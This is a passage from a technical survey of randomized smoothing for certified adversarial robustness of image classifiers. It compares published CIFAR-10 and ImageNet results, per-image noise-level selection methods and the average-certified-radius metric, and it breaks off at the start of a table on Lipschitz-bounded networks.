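Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have 81,000 parameters, compared with 86.6 million in the whole network. Prompt-tuning instead adds trainable inputs to each layer, and adapters insert small extra layers. Certification needs no denoiser, so each noisy copy takes a single pass through the ViT.

Fu and Wang report certified accuracies of 98.2% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10 with LoRA, but these figures are not comparable with those of earlier methods, which are all more than 20 points lower. The table gives their results by noise level, while the baseline figures in the same columns are certified accuracies at radii 0.25 to 1.0. The LoRA results also exceed the clean accuracies listed beside them (for example, 98.2% certified and 97.0% clean), which is impossible for one classifier on one set of images.

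More than 90% at noise level 1.0 would be far above any other result, even as plain accuracy. The noise may have been added after enlarging the images to the ViT's 224 by 224 input size. Each original pixel would then appear about 49 times with independent noise, and averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of seven. Radii measured on the enlarged images would also have to be divided by seven.

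Updating few weights is still a sound approach. In their own fine-tuning on ImageNet, Jang and colleagues used LoRA to train only 0.9 million parameters and reached 39.4% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, up from the 29.5% of Carlini and colleagues.

### Whether noise-trained classifiers still lead at large radii

Before these methods, classifiers trained directly on noisy images were clearly better at large radii. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 for two of those classifiers and three of the newer methods. The ensemble is the one Yang, Li and colleagues trained for diversity.

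| Base classifier | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, no denoiser | 38 | 33 | 29 | 18 |
| Diversity-trained ensemble, no denoiser | 39.8 | 36.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Denoiser and ViT, confidence-aware fine-tuning | 39.9 | 31.6 | 23.5 | – |
| Denoiser, local noise and SmoothAdv network | 41.2 | 36.2 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Denoiser and ResNet-110, adversarial noise | 46.6 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 27.2 |

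Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage remains, though it now begins at a larger radius. Their ViT matches the ensemble at radius 1.0 but trails it by 7 points at 1.5, despite its size and pretraining on far more images. This is the most reliable of the three newer results because it comes from the full test set. On ImageNet, their method leads the noise-trained networks at every radius, but those networks are ResNet-50s with less than a third as many parameters as its classifier and much less pretraining data.

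Adding local noise after denoising gives the best results at large radii among the methods whose reported figures are consistent with other work. Its classifier is still a SmoothAdv network, so this shows that a denoiser can add to the benefit of smoothing-specific training, but it doesn't establish whether a denoiser can replace that training.

Only the results with adversarial noise training suggest that a classifier with no previous smoothing training can take a clear lead. The classifier beats SmoothAdv by 7 to 9 points at radii of 1.5 and 2.0, which is too large a margin to be chance, but much of that margin was already there after fine-tuning with random noise, which was unusually successful. Certifying those networks on all 10,000 test images and repeating the fine-tuning independently would show whether the lead is real.

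## Choosing the noise level for each image

The best result at each radius usually comes from a different noise level, but anyone using a smoothed classifier has to pick one before knowing how strong an attack will be. Several methods instead choose the noise level separately for each image. This makes it difficult to keep the proof valid, because an attacker who changes the image may also change which noise level is chosen.

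### Why one noise level isn't enough

Some images can be classified correctly under more noise than others. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, measured for each CIFAR-10 training image the noise level at which the correct label loses its majority. The level was relatively high for ships, possibly because of the sea around them. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, cite similar results for noise-trained networks. Accuracy on cats fell from 67% at a noise level of 0.12 to 22% at 1.0, while accuracy on ships was still 68% at 1.0.

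Upper envelopes hide this problem. As Jeong and Shin point out, they assume that every test image arrives with the right noise level attached.

### How a changing noise level breaks the proof

The standard proof compares two noise distributions with the same standard deviation. If the standard deviations differ, a base classifier can tell the distributions apart even when both are centred at the same point, using only a sample's distance from that point.

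A base classifier could return "frog" for any input more than 13.58 from a given CIFAR-10 image and "cat" for anything closer. About 94% of the image's noisy copies lie beyond that distance at a noise level of 0.25, but only about 5% do at 0.24, so the smoothed classifier's label changes from frog to cat. An attacker could therefore change the prediction with an arbitrarily small perturbation if it lowered the noise level by 4%.

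Súkeník and colleagues showed that this is the worst case in general. The worst-case region is a ball or everything outside one, instead of a half-space. They also calculated how far the noise level can fall before no certificate is possible at any distance. On CIFAR-10, the lower level must be at least 97.3% of the original when the winning label has 90% of the votes, and at least 95.3% when it has 99.9%. Switching from 0.5 to 0.25 is far below both limits.

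### Storing regions or changing the noise slowly

*Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proposed searching for the noise level that gives each image the largest certified radius. Súkeník and colleagues found a two-dimensional counterexample showing that this radius can be wrong. In their example, the base classifier returns one label inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and another outside. For a point 50 units from the origin, the certified radius grows with the noise level, so the search keeps raising the noise. At a noise level of 20, the formula gives a radius of about 77, large enough to cover the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts at 0.25 settles on a low noise level, and the smoothed classifier returns the inside label.

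A later version of the method stores the certified ball around each test image. It gives any new image inside a stored ball the stored label, and shrinks new balls so they don't overlap old ones. A 2021 method by Wang and colleagues also stores regions at test time. Storing regions prevents contradictions, but it makes predictions depend on the order in which images arrive, so two devices with different histories can give the same image different labels.

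Súkeník and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the smoothing formula no longer matters once the memory enforces the guarantee. One could use hardly any noise and give all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5, and probably no two balls would overlap.

Their own solution lets the noise level vary slowly:

$$\sigma(x) = \sigma_b\exp\!\Big(r\Big(\frac1k\sum_{x_i\in N_k(x)}\|x-x_i\|_2 - m\Big)\Big).$$

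Here $\sigma_b$ is a base level, $N_k(x)$ contains the $k$ nearest training images, and $m$ is a constant. Images far from the training data get more noise, on the assumption that they also lie far from a decision boundary. With $r=0.01$, the noise level can change by only about 1% per unit of distance, so the certificate can be computed for the worst change within the radius.

This approach is valid but brings little benefit. It certified somewhat larger radii than constant noise at base noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally did worse at 0.5, and clean accuracy didn't change significantly. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) also call the improvement minor. They add that the optional test-time adjustment in *UniCR* is unsound for the reason Súkeník and colleagues gave, although its training-time adjustment is valid. Their own method uses a first noisy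 copy to mask irrelevant parts of the image, but the masking reduces the noise only for L-infinity attacks.

### The multiscale cascade

Jeong and Shin's cascade tries three noise levels for each image, starting with the highest. If one label wins more than half the votes at 1.0, the cascade returns that label. Otherwise it tries 0.5 and then 0.25, and abstains if no label has a majority at any level.

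The certificate has to cover the levels that the cascade skipped as well as the one where it stopped. Suppose it stops at $\sigma_k$ with label $\hat y$ and a vote share of at least $p$. If $q_{j,c}$ is an upper bound on the share of another label $c$ at a higher level $\sigma_j$, the certified radius is

$$R=\min\Big\{\sigma_k\Phi^{-1}(p),\;\min_{j>k,\;c\ne\hat y}\sigma_j\Phi^{-1}(1-q_{j,c})\Big\}.$$

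The second term is the distance at which a wrong label could gain a majority at a higher noise level and stop the cascade too early. For example, suppose "frog" has 95% of the votes at noise level 0.5, which would ordinarily certify a radius of 0.82. If "cat" has 45% of the votes at noise level 1.0, the cascade's radius falls to 0.13, but it stays at 0.82 if no wrong label has more than 20% at that level.

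The cascade therefore works best when the votes under heavy noise are either right or widely spread. Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model to encourage this. One loss rewards the correct label, except when the classifier is confidently wrong. A second loss applies when two noisy copies of an image get the same wrong label, and pushes one copy towards a different label.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent, using a ViT and 10,000 noisy copies per image.

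| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise level 0.25 | 89.5 | 59.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed noise level 1.0 | 48.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | 11.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed noise level 1.0, fine-tuned denoiser | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned denoiser | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 |

Compared with a fixed noise level of 1.0, the cascade raises clean accuracy by 27 points but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by less than four. At that radius, it is also 19 points below the fixed level of 0.25. The gains at larger radii come from fine-tuning the denoiser.

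Part of the reason is that the cascade stops at the highest noise level with a majority, even when a lower one would certify a larger radius. If the correct label has 55% of the votes at noise level 1.0 and 99% at 0.25, the cascade certifies a radius of 0.13, while the lower level alone would certify 0.58.

### A certificate for the choice itself

Dual Randomized Smoothing, which Sun and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, trains a network to choose the noise level and uses smoothing to certify that choice. Suppose $\sigma(x)$ is constant within a distance $R_\sigma$ of the image $x_0$, and let $R_c$ be the ordinary certified radius at $x_0$ for the noise level $\sigma(x_0)$. The theorem says that the prediction can't change for any $x$ with

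$$\|x-x_0\|_2 < \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

Within $R_\sigma$, every image gets the same noise level, so the method's predictions match those of a classifier that uses that level everywhere, and the standard certificate applies. Outside the ball, $\sigma(x)$ can change in any way. Sun and colleagues attribute this freedom to the proof that bounds the slope, but the Neyman-Pearson proof would work too, since the two noise distributions have equal width wherever the theorem applies. Sun and colleagues have formalized all their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check each step.

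Certification has two stages:

1. Add noise at level 1.0 to many copies of the image, denoise each copy with one pass of a diffusion model, and let a ResNet-110 vote for a noise level of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. CERTIFY returns the winning level and $R_\sigma$.
2. Add new noise at the chosen level, denoise again, and let a ViT vote for the image's class. CERTIFY returns the label and $R_c$.

The final radius is the smaller of the two. Each stage may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total failure probability is at most 0.001, even if the failures are correlated. Splitting the 0.001 allowance between the stages reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 with 100,000 copies, a noise level of 1.0 and 99% of the votes.

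For example, suppose 9,000 of 10,000 first-stage votes are for a noise level of 0.5. The lower bound on that share is about 0.89, which gives $R_\sigma \approx 1.22$. In the second stage, "frog" gets 9,900 of 10,000 votes at noise level 0.5, so $R_c$ and the final radius are both about 1.10. If only 7,000 first-stage votes had been for 0.5, $R_\sigma$ and the final radius would both be about 0.48, however reliably the ViT recognized the frog.

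### Training the noise estimator

The ResNet-110 needs training labels for the best noise level. Sun and colleagues certify each training image at all three levels with only 100 noisy copies, then turn the radii into soft labels:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp(R_i)}{\sum_j \exp(R_j)}.$$

If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, the middle level gets a target of 0.71. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the middle level's target is only 0.36, because choosing another level would reduce the radius by just 0.1. Consistency regularization makes the network's choice more stable under noise, which enlarges $R_\sigma$. Sun and colleagues then fine-tune the ViT on images denoised at the chosen levels. Training took about 19.5 hours on one graphics card.

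### Results against the cascade and fixed noise

The table gives certified accuracy in percent with 10,000 noisy copies per stage. Sun and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, and their fixed-noise results are lower than those Carlini and colleagues published.

| Method | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.25, off-the-shelf | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed 0.5, off-the-shelf | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
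| Fixed 1.0, off-the-shelf | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Dual, off-the-shelf classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned denoiser | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned classifier | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

The dual method's certified accuracy is about six points higher than the cascade's at radii 0.5 and 0.75, which Sun and colleagues report as relative gains of 15.6% and 20.0%. Its clean accuracy is six points lower, probably because it abstains whenever the first stage has no clear winner, while the cascade tries up to three noise levels.

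Fine-tuning the classifier in one method and the denoiser in the other probably doesn't explain the difference. Jeong and Shin tried both kinds of fine-tuning at noise level 0.5, and each gave an average certified radius of 0.664. The dual method's lead at larger radii is less certain, because Jeong and Shin's cascade with a differently pretrained ViT reached 20.1% at radius 1.25 and 8.8% at 2.0, more than the dual method in the table.

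The dual method compares less favourably with fixed noise. An off-the-shelf classifier at a fixed level of 0.5 beats the fine-tuned dual method at every radius in the table up to 1.25. Unlike that classifier, the dual method certifies some images at radius 2.0, but its 6.7% is below the 10% that a classifier would score by always predicting the same label. The pattern is similar on ImageNet, where the dual method certifies 48.0% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 41.0% for the cascade and 52.4% for a fixed level of 0.5.

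A shorter list of noise levels works better on CIFAR-10 if large radii don't matter. With only 0.25 and 0.5 to choose from and no fine-tuning, clean accuracy was 78.4%, and certified accuracy was 48.4% at radius 0.5 and 18.4% at 1.25. Compared with a fixed noise level of 0.5, clean accuracy was five points higher and certified accuracy was about one point lower at those two radii. Choosing is easier in the first stage, which also uses noise of 0.5 instead of 1.0. Adding 0.75 to the original list of three levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius.

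On one RTX 4090 graphics card, certification took 22.58 seconds per image with the dual method, 20.21 with the cascade and 14.07 with fixed noise. The dual method takes the same time for every image, while the cascade takes about 14, 28 or 42 seconds, depending on how many levels it tries.

### Routing between separately trained classifiers

The theorem allows a different base classifier at each noise level, so the first stage can send each image to one of several classifiers, each trained for its own noise level. The system can then combine a denoised classifier, which does well at small radii, with a noise-trained one, which does better at large radii.

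Sun and colleagues tested this with two experts. For noise level 0.25, they used a denoiser with a classifier fine-tuned by the method of Carlini and colleagues. For 1.0, they used a network they had published earlier, which was especially strong at large radii. Routing between them gave a better balance between small and large radii than using an off-the-shelf denoised classifier at both levels.

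The cascade loses clean accuracy when its networks are trained separately. When Jeong and Shin used noise-trained networks in it, clean accuracy was 70.7%, although the network for noise level 0.25 reached 87.0% alone. With consistency regularization, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 57.6%. A network at a high noise level can make a confident mistake that stops the cascade before it reaches a more accurate network. The router uses only the expert it selects, so the experts' predictions don't have to match.

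The router can't make an expert more robust, and an uncertain choice can reduce the certified radius. But replacing an expert only requires retraining the much smaller router. Sun and colleagues did not include an adversarially pretrained SmoothAdv network among their experts, although the theorem would allow it.

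## Comparing the CIFAR-10 results

Few of the published CIFAR-10 results can be fairly ranked against each other, because the experiments differ in network size, training data, noise levels, number of noisy copies per image and number of test images.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent at four radii. "Four" noise levels means 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and "three" leaves out 0.12. Parameter counts are in millions and include any denoiser. Carlini and colleagues collected the figures for consistency regularization, SmoothMix and the ensemble. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) supplied the rows for noise training with four noisy copies of each image per step and for a method that deliberately favours easy images. A dash marks a missing figure.

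| Method | Year | Network | Parameters | Extra data | Noise levels | Copies per image | Test images | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 2019 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | four | 100,000 | 10,000 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Noise training, four copies per step | 2024 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 |
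| SmoothAdv | 2019 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | four | 100,000 | 10,000 | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| SmoothAdv, pretrained | 2019 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | ImageNet32 | four | 100,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 62 | 52 | 38 |
| SmoothAdv, self-trained | 2019 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | 500,000 images | four | 100,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
| SmoothAdv, both | 2019 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | both | four | 100,000 | 10,000 | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 |
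| MACER | 2020 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | three | 100,000 | 500 | 71 | 59 | 46 | 38 |
| Consistency | 2020 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 68.8 | 58.1 | 48.5 | 37.8 |
| SmoothMix | 2021 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 67.9 | 57.9 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Confidence-aware training | 2022 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 |
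| Easy-image training | 2024 | ResNet-110 | 1.7 | none | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 |
| Ensemble | 2021 | up to ten ResNet-110s | up to 17 | none | three | 100,000 | 500 | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 |
| Custom denoiser, white-box | 2020 | ResNet-110 | 2–4 | none | four | 10,000 | 500 | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 2022 | Wide-ResNet | 86 | none | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
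| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned | 2022 | Wide-ResNet | 86 | none | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 2022 | ViT | 137 | ImageNet-21k | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned | 2022 | ViT | 137 | ImageNet-21k | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| DensePure | 2022 | ViT | 137 | ImageNet-21k | three | 100,000 | 500 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
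| DiffSmooth, SmoothAdv network | 2023 | ResNet-110 | 52 | none | three | 100,000 | 500 | – | 62.8 | – | 41.2 |
| DiffSmooth, self-trained network | 2023 | ResNet-110 | 52 | 500,000 images | three | 100,000 | 500 | – | 65.6 | – | 43.6 |
| Diffusion classifier | 2024 | diffusion model | 55 | none | three | 10,000 | 512 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |
| Confidence-aware fine-tuning | 2024 | ViT | 137 | ImageNet-21k | three | 100,000 | 10,000 | 80.3 | – | 54.5 | 39.9 |
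| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 2025 | ViT, ResNet-110 | 139 | ImageNet-21k | three, chosen per image | 10,000 per stage | 10,000 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | – |

The table omits LoRA training on noisy images and fine-tuning against adversarial noise, because their published figures conflict with other work.

The rows for a single ResNet-110 without extra data are the most comparable. In those rows, SmoothAdv reached 38% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 in 2019, and the best result five years later was 38.9%. Nearly all later progress at the four radii came with more data, more parameters or more computation per image.

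### Upper envelopes

Every row except the last is an upper envelope, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in that row. The next table shows how each method does if the user has to pick one network in advance. For each method, it gives the results of a network at noise level 0.5 that matches the envelope at radius 1.0, with the envelope's figures in parentheses.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
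|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 55 (61) | 43 (43) | 32 (32) | 22 (22) |
| SmoothAdv | 51 (73) | 46 (58) | 42 (48) | 38 (38) |
| Easy-image training | 54.8 (69.1) | 49.6 (59.3) | 44.4 (48.3) | 38.9 (38.9) |
| Diffusion denoiser, ViT | 65.8 (76.7) | 53.4 (63.0) | 41.8 (45.3) | 32.1 (32.1) |

The envelope raises the scores of some methods much more than others. With only its best network at radius 1.0, SmoothAdv loses 22 points at radius 0.25 and drops below plain noise training, because that network was trained against a strong attack. The off-the-shelf ViT loses 11 points and is then clearly ahead at the two smaller radii. Dual smoothing looks poor in the main table partly because it is the only method there not scored by an envelope.

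An envelope also leaves open which clean accuracy to report when two networks tie. At radius 1.0, the noise-trained networks at noise levels 0.5 and 1.0 both have 22% certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues list the clean accuracy of the network at noise level 1.0, which is 47%, and Carlini and colleagues list that of the network at 0.5, which is 66%. A new method with 57% clean accuracy would be ten points better than the baseline in Salman and colleagues' table and nine points worse in Carlini and colleagues' table.

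Envelopes are still reasonable for a user who knows which radius matters and can train a network for that radius. Sun and colleagues recommend them for this purpose and note that researchers studying deterministic certificates report results the same way.

### The missing noise level

Salman and colleagues report 80% to 81% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 for SmoothAdv with extra data, but Carlini and colleagues quote 74.9% for the same work. The figures differ because, for a uniform comparison, Carlini and colleagues took each paper's best result at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, which excludes the networks that Salman and colleagues trained at 0.12.

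The appendix to Salman and colleagues' paper supports this explanation, although it lists individual networks only for training without extra data. The best of these at noise level 0.12 has 74% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 (the summary has 73%), while the best at noise level 0.25 has 69%. Clean accuracy reaches 87% at noise level 0.12 and 82% at 0.25. The networks behind the 80% and 81% results have clean accuracies of 90% and 91%, so they almost certainly use noise level 0.12. The network that Carlini and colleagues quote has a clean accuracy of 84.3%, which is plausible for noise level 0.25 with extra data.

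The restriction doesn't explain everything. Without extra data, Carlini and colleagues report 67.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.25, although the appendix contains a network at noise level 0.25 that reaches 69%. They seem to have reused the network that was best at radius 0.5, since the entries for both radii have the same clean accuracy.

The missing noise level changes which method leads at radius 0.25.

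| Radius | SmoothAdv with extra data, four noise levels | The same, as quoted for three levels | Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81 | 74.9 | 79.3 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 63.4 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 | 52 | 51.9 | 48.7 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 39.6 | 35.5 |

The fine-tuned ViT leads in certified accuracy at the two smaller radii with three noise levels, but only at radius 0.5 with four. A network with one-eightieth of its parameters leads at every other radius in the four-level comparison. The smaller network's lead at radius 0.25 is less than two percentage points and comes from choosing the best of many networks on the test images, so it would be fairer to call that result a tie.

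The ViT might also improve at noise level 0.12. Carlini and colleagues note that their diffusion model could have handled other noise levels without retraining, but they didn't report results for any. The benefit is hard to guess from other methods because the lower noise level added about five points for SmoothAdv at radius 0.25 and nothing for plain noise training.

### Fewer noisy copies and unexplained differences

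In their dual smoothing paper, Sun and colleagues reran the off-the-shelf diffusion method and certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 63.0% in the original paper. They used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000.

Sun and colleagues estimate the effect of the sample count without running the network again. They calculate the vote share that a given radius requires with the new number of copies, then find how many images reach it in the old results. In their example, a network at noise level 1.0 certifies 36.5% of images at radius 0.5 with 100,000 copies. With 100 copies and a failure rate of 1%, the required vote share rises to 81%, and the expected certified accuracy falls to 31.6%.

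For the diffusion method at noise level 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires about 97.9% of the votes with 100,000 copies and 98.2% with 10,000. This difference is equivalent to increasing the radius by about 0.015. Accuracy falls by roughly 60 points per unit of radius there, so the difference accounts for about one of the six points. The table gives the same estimate for other settings.

| Noise level | Radius | Original | Rerun | Difference | Estimated effect of fewer copies |
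|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 88.1 | 86.6 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 45.3 | 35.3 | 10.0 | 5–6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 53.4 | 49.5 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 32.1 | 28.6 | 3.5 | 1 |

The sample count matters most near the largest radius that can be certified. At noise level 0.25 and radius 0.75, where certification with 10,000 noisy copies allows only three errors, the sample count explains more than half of the difference. At other noise levels and radii, it explains at most a third.

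The rest of the gap must come from the base classifier, which evidently labels noisy copies less accurately in the rerun. Both experiments used the full test set, so random selection of test images can't explain it. A different copy of the fine-tuned ViT or a different way of enlarging the images to its input size could be responsible, but nobody has traced the cause.

Other reruns also fall short of the original. Jeong and Shin measured 59.8% at radius 0.5 with 10,000 copies, and Xiao and colleagues measured 56.2% on 500 images. A new method can therefore appear to beat the diffusion baseline by several points only because it was compared with a rerun. Comparing two methods within one paper avoids this problem, but the gain may not be as large over the stronger original.

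### Small test sets and a weak baseline

The ensemble's published figures are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that it was tested on 500 images, with a standard error of about two points. Its 1.1-point lead over easy-image training at radius 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that it is better. The diffusion classifier leads the fine-tuned ViT by five points at the same radius. That is about two and a half standard errors, so the lead is probably real, especially as the diffusion classifier used only 10,000 copies.

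The 500 images used for the *MACER* row were also easier than average. On the full test set, Sun and colleagues measured 68.3%, 55.9%, 42.1% and 34.0%, three to four points lower at each radius than in that row.

The usual noise-trained baseline is weaker than it needs to be. When Sun and colleagues trained the same ResNet-110 for 150 epochs with four noisy copies of each image per step, certified accuracy rose from 61% to 66.7% at radius 0.25 and from 43% to 50.0% at radius 0.5. The gain was only about two points at radii 0.75 and 1.0.

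The stronger baseline helps show how much of SmoothAdv's gain comes from its attack, since SmoothAdv networks also train for longer and on up to eight copies per image. Against this baseline, SmoothAdv's advantage shrinks from 12 points to about 6 at radius 0.25 and from 15 to 8 at radius 0.5, but only from 16 to 14 at radius 1.0. The attack therefore matters most at large radii, while training without it can achieve roughly half of SmoothAdv's published gain at small radii.

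### Average certified radius

Many papers compare networks by a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). Misclassified images count as having a radius of zero, and the ACR equals the area under the accuracy curve.

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them trained their own networks and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR, although their networks were not better at every radius.

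Their main objection is that ACR rewards larger radii on easy images far more than progress on hard ones. Raising the correct label's vote share from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0% to 76% on another, although only the second change corrects a wrong prediction. Raising the share from 0% to 49% adds nothing.

They illustrate this with two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common classes. One always returns the same label, so it is wrong on half of the images. The other gives every image the correct label with 90% of the votes. The table gives each classifier's ACR at a noise level of 1.

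| Noisy copies | Always the same label | Always correct, 90% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies grows, and above 200 copies the useless classifier always scores higher. With 100,000 copies, it would score 1.91 and the accurate one 1.26.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR if certification uses enough noisy copies of each image. This matters little in practice on CIFAR-10, where such a classifier is right on only one image in ten. With 100,000 copies per image at noise level 1.0, its ACR is 0.38, compared with 0.534 for their noise-trained network. It would need about 150 million copies per image to exceed the network's ACR.

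#### Training for the metric

To show that the bias affects real networks, Sun and colleagues modified noise training to favour easy images. Their method makes three changes after the first 60 or 70 epochs.

1. It discards training images whose vote share for the correct label is below 40% or 50%, depending on the noise level. This leaves 91% of the images at noise level 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0.
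2. It trains more often on the images with the largest estimated radii, which it updates every ten epochs from 16 noisy copies per image.
3. It turns each noise vector towards a direction that causes an error, without changing its length. All vectors of the same length are equally likely under Gaussian noise, so the altered vector is as probable as the original.

The resulting ResNet-110 networks had ACRs of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at noise levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best earlier method, confidence-aware training, had 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815. Only the lead at noise level 1.0 is clearly larger than the variation between training runs.

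The next table shows the effect of the changes at noise level 0.5, with certified accuracy in percent.

| Training | ACR | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, four copies | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Discarding hard images | 0.627 | 68.4 | 49.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 0.672 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 32.4 | 16.7 |
| Altered noise only | 0.701 | 63.4 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 22.1 |
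| All three changes | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| Confidence-aware training | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |

The full method has a much higher ACR than noise training but mislabels or abstains on about 940 more of the 10,000 test images. The earlier methods show the same pattern. At all three noise levels, each has lower clean accuracy than noise training with four copies.

Sun and colleagues found further evidence by comparing the weight gradients from easy and hard training images. In noise training, the average gradient from an easy image (one with more than half the votes correct) is 0.45 times as large as that from a hard image. The ratio is 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for confidence-aware training.

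In the second and third rows of the table, however, discarding and reweighting leave clean accuracy practically unchanged and raise certified accuracy at every larger radius. A higher ACR therefore doesn't have to come at the expense of hard images. Clean accuracy drops when the method alters the noise, which is also its most adversarial step. ResNet-110 may be too small to learn the hardest images under this much noise, so training on them wastes capacity.

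#### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues recommend comparing networks by their best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels when the certification settings are the same. When the settings vary, they recommend comparing the distribution of the correct label's vote share over the test set, measured with 100,000 noisy copies of each image. One network is then better than another only if it has more images that reach each vote-share threshold from 50% to 100%.

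At a single noise level, this distribution contains the same information as the full accuracy curve, because each vote share corresponds to one radius. Its advantage is that readers can convert it to results for any number of copies or failure rate.

The criterion leaves many comparisons undecided. At noise level 0.5, confidence-aware training beats SmoothMix at every vote share, but noise training beats every other method at vote shares up to about 65%. Easy-image training has the highest ACR but is the worst of the seven methods at vote shares below 75%.

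ACR does have a sensible interpretation. If an attack is equally likely to have any strength up to the ceiling, ACR divided by the ceiling is the expected certified accuracy. At noise level 0.5, that is about 40% for easy-image training and 29% for noise training. Certified accuracy can also be biased towards easy images. At radius 1.0 and the same noise level, it counts only images with at least 97.7% of the votes. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, because the newer methods certify more images at large radii. ACR is most misleading when reported without the accuracy curve or the clean accuracy.

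### Deterministic certificates from Lipschitz-bounded networks

Some networks provide an L2 certificate without any noise. Their designers constrain the weights so that the vector of class scores can change by at most $L$ times the distance the image moves. If the top score leads the next one by $m$, the label can't change within

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ appears because a perturbation can lower one score while raising the other. With $L=1$ and a lead of 1, the certified radius is 0.71.

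Randomized smoothing relies on a similar slope bound, but the bound comes from the added noise. The network's weights therefore need no constraint, but the vote share has to be estimated by sampling. A Lipschitz-bounded network has the bound built in, and the top class's lead over the runner-up can be computed exactly in a single pass.

This makes a large difference to the compute required, because a smoothed classifier usually needs 100,000 passes for a certificate and many even for an uncertified prediction. The deterministic guarantee also avoids smoothing's 0.1% chance of failure per image. However, as Sun and colleagues note, deterministic methods scale poorly to large models, whereas smoothing can use any pretrained network.

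Accuracies should be compared at the same radius. Papers on Lipschitz-bounded networks usually report radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, which the main table does not include. Linear interpolation between the published smoothing results at noise level 0.25 gives approximate accuracies at these radii, in percent.

| Smoothed classifier | Extra data | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
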